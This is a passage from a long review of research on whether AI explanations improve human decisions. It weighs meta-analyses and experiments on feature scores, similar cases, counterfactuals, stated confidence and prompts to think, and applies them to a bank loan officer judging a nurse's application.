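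One of the researchers picked out the most convincing phrases in each review by hand, but people who saw those phrases were no more accurate than people who saw the AI's own highlights. On the beer reviews, however, 70% of the people who saw the hand-picked phrases called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of the control group.

### The size of the average effect

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. Because the experiments use different tasks, researchers usually express each result as a standardised difference, meaning the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much individual scores vary.

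*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) was the first to pool studies on this question, using nine suitable articles. People performed 0.59 standard deviations better with AI predictions and explanations than with no AI support. Compared with predictions alone, the improvement was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.30, which is too wide to distinguish a small benefit from no effect or a small harm.

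Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, repeated the analysis with 27 articles reporting 33 studies. All the studies used classification tasks and assigned each participant to only one condition. The comparison of XAI-based support with no support covers 4,589 participants, and the comparison with AI-only support covers 7,706.

The table's last column converts the effects into correct decisions, assuming a standard deviation of 11 percentage points in people's accuracy scores. The standard deviation was 10.9 points in the COMPAS and income experiment.

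| Comparison | Effect in standard deviations | 95% interval | Extra right decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained support against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 5.7 |
| Explained against AI-only support, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 1.0 |
| Only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.6 |
| Only studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Only studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | 3.1 |

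An explanation therefore adds about one right decision in 100, on average, to what people achieve with the prediction alone. This conversion is rough because it depends on how much scores vary. On the beer reviews, where scores varied by only five or six points, an effect of 0.09 would be half a decision in 100. The conversion also depends on the number of cases, because luck affects a score based on 16 cases more than one based on 50, so the same real gain is smaller when measured in standard deviations.

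Even one decision in 100 is probably too high an estimate, because studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits from explanations. "Risk of bias" refers to weaknesses in how researchers ran or reported a study, such as failing to describe how they assigned people to groups, or excluding many participants afterwards. The differences in benefit between the three levels of risk are statistically significant. Without the four studies at high risk, the pooled effect falls to 0.07, and its interval includes zero. Haag gives a p-value of 0.02 for the studies with some concerns, but this doesn't fit the interval in the table, which also includes zero.

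Most of the experiments Haag analyzed are consistent with the same small effect of explanations. Five unusual results out of 68 account for most of the variation between studies. When Haag removed them, the average effect was 0.10, and chance could account for all but about 15% of the remaining variation, although removing outliers always makes results look more uniform. Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation but concludes that the benefit depends heavily on the task and how the explanation fits it. The evidence for such strong dependence on the task is weaker than that conclusion suggests.

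A small effect could still be worth having. In the earlier cost comparison, the black box made 1,400 errors in 10,000 applications, which cost 5.7 million, or about 4,070 each. If adding explanations prevented 100 errors of average cost, the bank would save about 407,000 per 10,000 applications, slightly more than the 390,000 it would lose by switching to the readable model. At the low-risk estimate of 0.05, the saving is a little over half as large, and the data are also consistent with no saving.

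### Generative AI and the better of the two

The studies in these two meta-analyses test what an explanation adds. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone examined complementary performance, which means that people with an AI do better than either alone. They pooled 370 results, mostly from before generative AI. People with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second difference varied with the ability of the people, the ability of the AI and the type of task. Vaccaro and colleagues did not single out explanations as a factor.

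Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since automated this work in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for experiments on generative AI, read the papers and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier analysis. People with an AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with an AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35.

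The automated pipeline could have introduced errors. A second AI system agreed with 83% of its decisions about which papers to include, and the human checks covered only 30 papers at each stage. But the pattern is the same as in 2024, when people did the extraction, so the main conclusion probably doesn't depend on such errors.

In the new analysis, people also gained more from an AI that gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This doesn't necessarily contradict Haag, because the two analyses make different comparisons. Haag compares people who saw a prediction and an explanation with people who saw only a prediction, which gives the estimate of 0.09. Vaccaro and colleagues compare people who had an AI's help with people who had none, then check whether the difference is larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

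The experiments that included explanations may differ from the others in other ways. For example, people gained more when the AI was better than they were, so if researchers tended to include explanations when they tested stronger AI systems, those experiments would show larger gains even if nobody read the explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature of the experiments separately, did not correct for the number of tests, and describe the results as exploratory. They report the association between explanations and gains only for the comparison with people alone, not for the comparison with the better of people alone and the AI alone.

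The analysis excludes simple predictive models, so its results apply more to an officer who discusses a file with a chatbot than to one who sees a default prediction.

### Counting right and wrong advice separately

An average gain of one decision in 100 could come from better judgment or from following the AI more often. The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* can help separate the two. In it, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right 75% of the time. Half also saw the model's explanation in plain language.

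| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Followed wrong advice | 60.0% | 62.3% |

The difference for wrong advice could be due to chance. Since the advice was right three times as often as it was wrong, total accuracy rose by about three points. This gain is a quarter of a standard deviation, well above Haag's average, but the evidence for it is borderline. It passed the planned one-sided test, but the two-sided interval just reaches zero.

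The participants had a lot to gain from always following the AI's advice. They overrode it in 30.5% of decisions, and about two thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Even the most accurate group got 66.9% right, compared with 75% for the AI.

Some participants also saw the model's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the technical details. When the two conclusions agreed, these participants followed correct advice more often (80.0%, against 70.8% for people who saw only the overall advice), but they caught fewer of the model's mistakes (25.0% against 37.5%). The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was no more accurate when the conclusions agreed than when they differed. People treated agreement as confirmation, although both conclusions came from the same language model and could share its errors.

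*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction by showing them one after the other. In the study, 27 students worked on visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. They answered alone, then again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time after seeing its explanation, either a short text or a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the AI.

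| | Right answers | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The prediction improved the students' accuracy without raising their confidence, while the explanation only made them more confident. This would be bad for a loan officer, who might check an application less carefully when she feels surer of her decision.

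However, the design may understate how much explanations can help. By the time the students saw one, they had already answered the same puzzle twice and may have been reluctant to change their minds again. A second experiment by Cohen and colleagues, meant to compare forms of support directly, avoided this problem because the 80 students with AI support answered each puzzle only once, with the prediction and any explanation or probabilities already on the screen. Another 20 students had no AI support. The AI was right on 60% of the puzzles. The four groups with AI support scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, and explanations made no significant difference. With only 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of the size that Haag found.

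### A case where explanations helped

The third experiment by Cohen and colleagues is the clearest counterexample to these results. Eighty students answered ten logic questions from the law school entrance test, with advice from a language model that was right on six of the ten.

| What students saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice and answered correctly | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
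| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the language model's explanations did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so they were not merely following the AI more often. They were also more accurate than the AI alone, which would have scored 60%. They scored 24 points higher than the prediction-only group, a far larger difference than Haag's average.

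This result is tentative because it is based on 20 students per group and ten questions, only four of which came with wrong advice. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for total accuracy as for the rejection of wrong advice, so one of the two is probably a mistake, although the percentages are consistent. The expert explanations came from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where they did no better than a prediction with a confidence score.

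Still, explanations could plausibly help with logic questions. Everything a student needs to find the answer is in the question, so she can check each step of an argument against the text. If the language model's answer is wrong, its argument must contain a bad step, which a careful reader may find. The visual puzzles also contain everything needed to solve them, but a written explanation of a pattern of shapes is harder to check against the picture.

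A loan application is different because the file doesn't show whether the applicant will repay. The officer can confirm that the nurse paid two bills late, but she can't tell from that whether he will default. An explanation of a wrong prediction may therefore contain no error for her to find.

### People with expertise or facts of their own

The participants in these experiments were online workers, students and ordinary car buyers. The car experiment excluded professional dealers. Vaccaro and colleagues found that online workers tended to gain less from an AI's help than other participants, so experiments with them may underestimate what professionals could gain. But that finding is about the AI's help as a whole, not explanations alone.

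In the blood-oxygen study in Bansal and colleagues' list, people improved greatly on a medical task, but only in comparison with unaided judgment.

Explanations that made clinicians follow an AI's advice more often would probably improve their accuracy only slightly, unless they also helped clinicians choose when to follow it. There is room for such help, because where clinicians failed to do better than the AI in the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues counted, it was mainly because they ignored right advice. But the formula for random switching gives only a small gain from following advice more often without choosing better. In the study of knee scans, the AI was right in 80% of decisions and the radiologists alone in 76%. If an explanation made radiologists switch to the AI's answer in an extra 5% of disagreements, whichever side was right, their accuracy would rise by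 5% of that 4-point gap, or 0.2 percentage points.

A loan officer may also know facts that the model lacks, such as the nurse's permanent contract. In most of these experiments, participants had only the same reviews, personal details or car listings as the AI, so an explanation could hardly prompt them to use such facts. If explanations help mainly by prompting people to use what they alone know, these experiments would have missed most of the benefit. No result here shows that explanations do help in this way, so the bank would have to test it on its own officers.

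That test needs more decisions if the bank hopes to detect a smaller gain. Suppose officers with AI-only support get 77% of decisions right and differ from each other only by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of five percentage points, the bank needs about 1,100 decisions in each group, which 28 officers could provide by judging 40 old loans each. For the same chance of detecting a one-point gain, it needs about 28,000 per group.

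## Choosing which explanation to show, and whether to combine them

The bank could show its officer feature scores, similar past loans, a counterfactual, or several together. The choice is hard because no one kind of explanation reliably helps people catch the model's errors. Two experiments that compared feature scores with examples found almost opposite patterns, and the likely reasons for the difference may be more useful to a bank than either result.

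### Examples that expose the model's past errors

For *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they made decisions with an AI's help. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, using facts such as age and occupation. The other half read online biographies and picked each person's profession from five options.

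Participants first judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same cases again with the AI's prediction. Eight of the cases also came with LIME feature scores, and the other eight came with the two most similar cases from the training data. Each similar case included the AI's prediction and the true answer, so participants could see whether the AI had been right about it. The AI was right on 10 of the 16 cases.

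These are the results for both tasks together:

| Who was right at first | Final answer right, with feature scores | Final answer right, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both the person and the AI | 89 of 95 | 88 of 88 |
| Only the AI | 25 of 35 | 26 of 42 |
| Only the person | 13 of 31 | 24 of 38 |
| Neither | 3 of 47 | 10 of 40 |
| Total | 130 of 208 (62.5%) | 148 of 208 (71.2%) |

With examples, people did better than they had alone (about 61%) and better than the AI (62.5%). When the AI was right, people got 114 of 130 answers right with either kind of explanation. The whole difference came from the cases where the AI was wrong, in which people got 34 of 78 right with examples and 16 of 78 with feature scores.

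Most of that benefit came from 23 decisions in which people were shown two similar cases and the AI had been wrong about both. The AI was also wrong about the new case in all 23, and people got 20 of them right. In the other 55 decisions where the AI was wrong, people got only 14 right (25%), not much better than the 21% they got right with feature scores. Those 23 decisions may have been easier, since people had got 15 of them right on their own.

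The feature scores also contained signs that the AI might be wrong, but people rarely noticed them. When the scores for and against the prediction nearly cancelled out, the AI was wrong in 41 of 64 decisions, and people got only 9 of those 41 right. Scores that nearly cancel out usually mean that the model came close to giving the other answer. A bank can show this more directly by displaying the model's estimated probability.

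The advantage of examples is uncertain, because even if all the decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from just below zero to about 18 points. Nobody saw the prediction without an explanation, so the experiment can't show that examples improve on the prediction alone. The AI was also wrong more often than a bank's model would be. If the rates in the table held for the bank's 100 applications, where the model is right on 80, officers would decide about 81 correctly with examples and 75 with feature scores, compared with 80 for the model alone.

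### Three routes to overruling the model

From what people said as they worked, Chen and colleagues identified three ways in which they came to override a prediction:

- They had a strong view of the answer. One participant ignored a prediction about a truck driver because he knew that some drivers who haul private goods earn good money.
- They found a fault in the explanation. Another noticed that the AI had picked up the word "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct".
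- They saw a sign that the prediction was unreliable, such as the AI's errors on both similar cases.

People also rejected correct predictions in these ways. When shown feature scores, they abandoned six correct answers that matched the AI's, mostly because they disagreed with a detail such as the exact weight of one feature.

Feature scores seemed to weaken people's own views. In the biographies, coloured highlights covered the text, and one participant complained that they made her "think less". With feature scores, people changed a right answer after wrong advice from the AI 18 times. In eight of these cases they said they had no strong view, in six they found the explanation convincing, and in four they disagreed with the explanation but followed the AI anyway.

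Examples let people read the case first and form a view. They sometimes also supplied new facts. One participant learned from a similar biography that an organisation was involved in teaching, and changed their answer from psychologist to teacher.

These participants had no private facts about the people they judged. A loan officer may know something relevant to one of the feature scores, such as the nurse's permanent contract, so she may get more from the scores than they did.

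### A larger experiment with a different pattern

The bird-identification experiment by Casolin and colleagues, with 274 participants, compared feature scores, examples and a combination of the two with AI-only support.

| What people saw | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Prediction and feature scores | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Prediction and examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
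| Prediction and both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

No explanation improved on the prediction alone. People who saw examples, with or without feature scores, accepted more corrections than people who saw only feature scores. But they also gave up more of their own right answers than people who saw only the prediction. Both differences were statistically significant.

The pattern was reversed in the think-aloud study. People accepted useful corrections more often with feature scores (71%) than with examples (62%). When the advice was wrong, they kept their right answers less often with feature scores (42%) than with examples (63%).

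Combining the two kinds of explanation did not help people identify birds. The combined display added feature highlights to the similar images, so it mostly repeated the same information, and Casolin and colleagues suspect that it overloaded people. They contrast their result, which came from combining two visual explanations, with an experiment by Robbemond and colleagues in which combining different forms of presentation made decisions more accurate. The combined dashboard in EXMOS also did well, but its panels each showed different information, and its users were correcting a dataset rather than judging cases.

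The effects of examples on reliance appeared only among people who were already at least as accurate as the AI. On the harder photographs, these people seemed to lose accuracy with every kind of explanation and gain a little with the prediction alone. Those differences were not significant, but they are a reason to test explanations separately on a bank's best officers.

### Why the two experiments differ

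The most likely reason is that the examples showed different things. Casolin and colleagues left out all labels to keep the examples comparable with the feature scores, which contained no such information. For four of the five photographs that the AI got wrong, both similar images showed the species it had wrongly named, so people saw two similar-looking birds that appeared to confirm the mistake. The examples in the think-aloud study included the true answers, which could reveal that the AI had made the same mistake before.

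The two studies also selected similar cases in different ways. The bird study compared images by the network's activations, much as a twin-system does, but didn't weight the activations by their contribution to the prediction, so it only partly tests how twin-system examples affect people. Chen and colleagues compared the input features directly, without using the model's internal workings. The examples that helped people therefore reflected the model's processing less closely, which suggests that people used them more as a record of the AI's errors than as a description of its reasoning.

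Thinking aloud may have mattered too. People who have to describe what they are looking at will probably examine an explanation more closely than people working through a pile of applications. Casolin and colleagues wondered whether examples would help as much if people weren't thinking aloud.

The tasks also differed. A similar biography can contain a useful new fact, but a similar photograph may add little when people already have a reference image of every species, as they did in the bird study. Finally, an experiment with 26 people is more likely than one with 274 to produce a large difference by chance.

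A bank can test how much the outcomes matter by showing two groups of officers the same similar loans, but giving only one group the repayment outcomes and the model's earlier predictions. These should again be loans the model did not train on. Otherwise, officers would seldom see the model's mistakes on similar loans, which were the warning that helped people in the think-aloud study.

### The average effect of each type

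Haag's meta-analysis compares each type of explanation with AI-only support. The last column again uses an assumed standard deviation of 11 percentage points in people's scores.

| Type of explanation | Effect in standard deviations | 95% interval | Extra right decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 | 1.2 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 | 0.8 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 | −0.2 |

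These results don't show that feature scores are the best choice, although they are the only type with a significant benefit. The differences between types could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49), and the intervals for examples and counterfactuals include benefits larger than the estimate for feature scores.

These averages can't show whether including outcomes makes examples useful, because Haag did not separate examples that showed outcomes from those that didn't. The analysis also excludes experiments in which each person worked under several conditions, such as the think-aloud study.

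Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the mental steps a task requires. Counterfactuals, for example, may be better suited to exploring how a model behaves than to classifying cases quickly. This is plausible, but it is easy to say after an experiment that a successful explanation suited the task and a failed one didn't. A bank would need a way to measure the fit beforehand to use the theory to choose an explanation.

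### Confidence had more influence than the type of explanation

An experiment with loan applications comes closest to the officer's task. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) recruited 288 people, most of whom had little experience of approving loans. Each person judged eight applications. One group had no AI support. A second saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its accuracy in testing. The other four groups also saw one type of explanation each: similar applications, SHAP scores, an if-then rule or counterfactuals.

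People followed the AI in 84% of decisions when its stated confidence was high and in 61% when it was low. No type of explanation raised accuracy enough to meet the researchers' preset significance threshold. Counterfactuals came closest, although people found them harder to understand than feature scores.

Being influenced by the AI's confidence did not help people here. The researchers had chosen the applications so that two of the four high-confidence predictions were wrong, but only one of the four low-confidence ones. As a result, people followed wrong advice more often (77%) than right advice (69%). They got 52% of the decisions right, while the AI got 62.5%. In ordinary use, high confidence should go with fewer errors, but a bank has to check this, for example by checking that about 62% of past applicants defaulted among those the model gave a risk of about 62%.

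The similar applications had no measurable effect. They included the AI's predictions but not the actual outcomes, so people couldn't use them to spot errors. This result fits the idea that outcomes make examples useful, but doesn't test it.

The paper also reports that counterfactuals made people rely more on right predictions, but its exploratory results can be read differently. If the statistical model uses wrong predictions as the baseline, as is common, the coefficients mean that counterfactuals mainly helped people reject wrong predictions and barely changed how much they relied on right ones. That would be a more valuable effect, but the evidence for it comes from only three applications.

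In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), the same researchers combined data from 146 people in the loan experiment with data from 96 people who had screened job candidates. They compared feature scores for the individual case with rules or summaries of the model. These are the accuracy rates that their statistical model implies for cases where the AI was right:

| | Low confidence | High confidence |
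|---|---|---|
| Rules or summaries | 49% | 73% |
| Feature scores | 59% | 81% |

High confidence raised people's accuracy by more than 20 points, and feature scores raised it by 8 or 9. But every AI prediction in this table was right, so the higher accuracy shows only that people agreed with the AI more often.

When the AI's predictions were wrong and had low confidence, Cau and Spano found that feature scores seemed to make people who enjoy difficult thinking copy its mistakes more often and other people copy them less often. The evidence is weak because it comes from only 133 decisions, has a p-value of 0.041, and the percentages in the text don't match those implied by the coefficients. In the full loan experiment, enjoying difficult thinking made no measurable difference to accuracy, so a bank has little reason to choose explanations based on loan officers' personalities.

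### When the explanation itself is wrong

An explanation can be wrong even if the prediction is right. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of such errors on 136 people with different levels of skill at identifying birds. Participants first classified photographs alone, then saw an AI's answer with an explanation, either in words or as similar images. The researchers counted an explanation as wrong if it did not fit the predicted species. Wrong explanations affected both people's reliance on the AI and the accuracy of the person and the AI together.

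Casolin and colleagues describe an earlier bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues (2024), in which similar images that didn't match the AI's answer were especially misleading. People may have used the match between the images and the answer as a quick test of whether to trust the AI. This shortcut can lead people to reject a right answer because the images don't match it, or accept a wrong answer because they do. Experts were more likely than others to accept a wrong answer when the images matched it, possibly because they recognised the species in the images and took the match as confirmation.

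These results seem to conflict with the think-aloud study, where contradictory examples were the most useful kind. But whether a contradiction helps or misleads depends on how often it accompanies a wrong prediction, and a bank can measure this before it shows any examples to officers. For each of 10,000 test loans, the developer finds the two most similar past loans that the model did not train on and checks whether the model was right about them. Suppose this gives the following results:

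| The model's record on the two similar loans | Test loans | Model wrong on the test loan |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both | 7,500 | 825 (11%) |
| Wrong on one | 2,100 | 395 (19%) |
| Wrong on both | 400 | 180 (45%) |

Two errors on similar loans are a warning, because the model's error rate is 45% when they appear, compared with 14% overall. But an officer who overruled the model on all 400 of those loans would correct 180 decisions and reverse 220 that were right. In the think-aloud study, people could safely treat two errors as proof that the AI was wrong, because it was wrong every time they appeared. The loan officer should instead treat them as a reason to look for more evidence, such as the nurse's employment contract. The bank should therefore show the 45% error rate next to the examples.

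Wrong feature scores are harder to notice because the officer has no outcome to compare the chart with, so she depends on the developer's faithfulness tests.

### Showing similar cases from each possible outcome

If every similar case shown has the outcome that the model predicts, the examples can only support the prediction. A developer can avoid this by including similar cases with the other outcome, so that a loan officer sees the few most similar borrowers who defaulted and the few most similar who repaid. In a task with many possible answers, such as naming a bird, the display could show the most similar images from each of the three species that the model ranks highest, so that the user can compare the case with each alternative.

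Showing one borrower who defaulted beside one who repaid can make the evidence look evenly split when it isn't. If nine of the ten borrowers most similar to the nurse defaulted, for example, the officer would not see that from the pair alone. The bank should therefore also show how many of the ten defaulted. It should say how similar each borrower is to the nurse too, because the nearest one who repaid may be much less similar than the nearest one who defaulted.

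The evidence from related designs is not encouraging. According to Chen and colleagues, Wang and Yin looked specifically for examples with different true answers. In Wang and Yin's experiment, examples did less than feature scores to improve appropriate reliance. Bansal and colleagues found no significant gain from highlighting the alternative answer as well as the predicted one.

Neither experiment tested loan officers who could see what happened to similar borrowers from both groups. The design may still have an advantage over ordinary twin-system examples. Keane, Kenny and colleagues found that examples can make a network's errors seem more reasonable, and a close case with the other outcome might counteract that. To test this, the bank could compare three groups of officers: one that sees only the prediction, one that also sees the ten nearest loans, and one that also sees ten loans made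 up of the nearest from each outcome.

### A guide to choosing

Which explanation to show, and whether to combine several, depends on the task, the data and what the user already knows. Much of the practical advice goes beyond what researchers have tested.

| Situation | What to show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a probability | The probability, after checking it against past outcomes | Tested: stated confidence strongly affects reliance. Inferred: a checked probability will improve an officer's decisions. |
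| The user can check an argument against the case, as in a logic question | A short written argument | Tested in one small experiment, with a large benefit. |
| Tables or text, with known outcomes for past cases | A few similar cases, with their outcomes and the model's earlier predictions | Tested on 26 people without an AI-only group. Inferred for loans. |
| Images, and users about as accurate as the model | The prediction without unlabelled similar images | Tested on 274 people: examples led them to give up more right answers. |
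| The user knows facts that the model lacks | Feature scores that show which inputs those facts affect | Inferred. |
| The training data contain few similar cases | The number of such cases and the model's record on that group | Inferred. |
| An applicant wants to know what to change | A counterfactual with a change that the applicant can make | Inferred from its purpose. Its effect on the accuracy of decisions is uncertain. |
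| Several explanations are available | Only those that add different information | Tested: repeating information did not help with birds. Inferred: different information will help with single decisions. |

Users' expertise can affect the choice of explanation. Cau and Spano cite an experiment by Wang and Yin on predicting reoffending, in which feature scores came closest to meeting several aims, including understanding the model and recognising its uncertainty, for users who knew something about the subject. Experts may therefore make better use of feature scores than novices. But experts also start with more correct answers, and the bird experiments suggest that seeing convincing examples can lead them to abandon those answers.

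For the nurse's application, a reasonable first screen would show the 62%, the warning that the bank has made few loans to recent arrivals, and the feature scores. The officer could use the scores to see where the nurse's permanent contract matters. The next thing to test would be showing similar loans with their outcomes, although most would probably be to long-term residents, and the model's record on those borrowers may not apply to the nurse.

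## Getting people to check the model's advice

The 62%, the warning about recent arrivals and the feature scores will improve the officer's decision only if they lead her to check something, such as whether the nurse has a permanent contract. That depends on what she can check, how much effort it takes and what she gains from it.

### What an explanation lets people verify

Suppose an AI predicts that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze to check the prediction. If the AI also marks a path, she only has to follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues that explanations help a person and an AI together outperform either one alone only if they make the answer easier to check than to work out. In the maze example, the person can benefit even from an AI that makes more mistakes than she does, because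 she can accept the paths that cross no walls and solve only the remaining mazes herself.

The check can sometimes confirm the model's answer but not disprove it. If the marked path crosses a wall, there may still be another way through. An incomplete explanation can also help, and Fok and Weld expect that marking 90% of the path would be enough. But if the question is which of three exits is nearest, they expect no benefit from marking the path to one exit, because the person would still have to find the paths to the other two. They did not test either conjecture.

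A person can check a route through a maze, but nothing on the officer's screen can confirm that the nurse will default, because that depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. An explanation may still expose an obvious fault, as when a lung cancer model highlights a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this is rare because models often make mistakes for plausible reasons. Even when the reason is absurd, the prediction may be right, so the person has to judge the case from scratch.

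They support the argument with 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's prediction, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true when people saw only the prediction and its confidence.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known. One of their classifications is doubtful. They count short arguments about law school logic questions as explanations that don't allow verification, although arguments of this kind helped students in the small experiment by Cohen and colleagues.

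Fok and Weld also conclude that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. This makes sense for the maze, where a path that reaches the exit is a good answer however the AI found it. It makes less sense for the loan, because the officer can't verify the prediction. She has to judge it partly by the model's reasons, and an unfaithful chart would misrepresent them.

### When checking is worth the effort

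People don't always check what they could. In five studies published in 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues explained over-reliance as a matter of costs and benefits: people check an AI's advice when checking is cheap or the reward is high. In a simple form, a person checks if

p × G > C,

where p is the chance that checking will improve her answer, G is what she gains if it does, and C is the cost of checking in time and effort.

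Suppose someone earns 20 cents for each maze she gets right, values her time at 12 cents a minute, and knows that the AI is wrong about one maze in five. Checking the AI's answer gains her 0.2 × 20 = 4 cents on average. If she has to solve the maze to check it, and that takes a minute, checking costs 12 cents, so she accepts the AI's answer. If the AI marks a path through the maze, following it takes five seconds and costs 1 cent. Even if she then solves every maze where the path fails, her average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 12 = 3.4 cents, which is less than the 4 cents she gains, so she checks. With a reward of 80 cents, she would gain 16 cents on average, which is more than the 12 cents it costs to solve the maze, so she would check even without a marked path.

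The same inequality applies to the nurse. In the earlier example, 40% of the recent arrivals whom the model predicted would default did so. Suppose half of these applicants had permanent contracts, and 10% of those defaulted, compared with 70% of the rest. Without checking, the officer should decline them all. If she asks to see their contracts and lends only to those with permanent ones, the bank earns an average of 0.9 × 1,500 − 0.1 × 6,000 = 750 on each loan. With p = 0.5 and G = 750, the check is worth 375 to the bank, far more than the cost of half an hour of her time.

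The officer may gain nothing from checking. If she declines the nurse's application, nobody will learn whether he would have repaid, so she gets no credit for checking and no blame for skipping it. If the bank also judges her by how many files she completes, she has good reason to accept the prediction. An explanation can lower C by pointing her to the input worth checking, but it does little to raise G. To raise G, the bank could review a sample of declined applications and reward officers who asked for documents that might have changed the decision.

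On both accounts, an explanation helps when it makes checking easier. The verification argument is about whether people can tell a right answer from a wrong one. If they can't, p is close to zero and a higher reward achieves little. On the cost-benefit account, people may also ignore even a marked path if they have nothing to gain, and may check without any explanation if enough is at stake. This account fits the nurse's case better, because the officer can't verify the prediction but can easily find a fact that changes the odds.

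People may pay little attention to an AI's explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people who received it did not comply, though some may have read it and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong.

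They may have had little reason to read it, because in every case with the hidden instruction, the AI's suggestion matched the person's first answer. Across the whole experiment, people spent about half as long on their final answer when the two matched. Quick answers were no worse than slow ones, perhaps because people spent longer on the harder cases. A bank should therefore put an important warning next to the prediction, so that an officer sees it even if the prediction confirms her view and she skips the explanation.

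### Prompts to think, and what they cost

The bank can require the officer to record her own decision before she sees the prediction. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing. Spillner and colleagues summarise three experiments that included this step. Deciding first improved the joint performance of people and the AI in Green and Chen's experiment (2019). In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues (2022), people who decided first agreed with the AI less often. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three cognitive forcing designs, including deciding first. The designs reduced over-reliance more than a simple explanation did, but people liked them less.

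Following the AI less often helps only if people reject its advice when it is wrong. In the 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people who decided before seeing the AI's advice were slightly worse at this. Deciding first also takes time, because the officer has to study every file as if she had no help. The bank could limit this step to applications that trigger the recent-arrivals warning.

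A milder option is to hold back the prediction for 30 seconds while the officer reads the file. This gives her time to form a view, but she may spend it on something else. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of delay, showing explanations word by word to encourage people to read them. Every explanation appeared this way, so the experiment doesn't show whether the delay helped.

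Showing the model's confidence takes almost none of the officer's time. Marusich and colleagues cite their own 2024 experiment, in which people made better decisions when they were given information about the model's uncertainty than when they saw only its prediction. But people also follow stated confidence when it is uninformative. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) chose fact-checking claims so that the AI's stated certainty was unrelated to whether it was right. People still used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when its certainty was high and 47% when it was low.

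### Feedback on outcomes

People may need to see how cases turn out before they can learn when to trust a model. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024. Only ten included outcome feedback, meaning participants learned the right answer after each case. The table compares people helped by an AI with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

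| Experiments | Number of results | Difference in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

When people had explanations, results were 0.60 standard deviations better with feedback than without it (interval 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations improve joint performance only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is.

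That conclusion is too strong. No study gave feedback to only some of its participants, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. The pattern held when the researchers adjusted for the study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded. But the interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, and the comparison is with the better of the person or the AI working alone, not with people who got the AI's advice without explanations. Bansal and colleagues gave people feedback on every review, yet explanations did not significantly raise accuracy.

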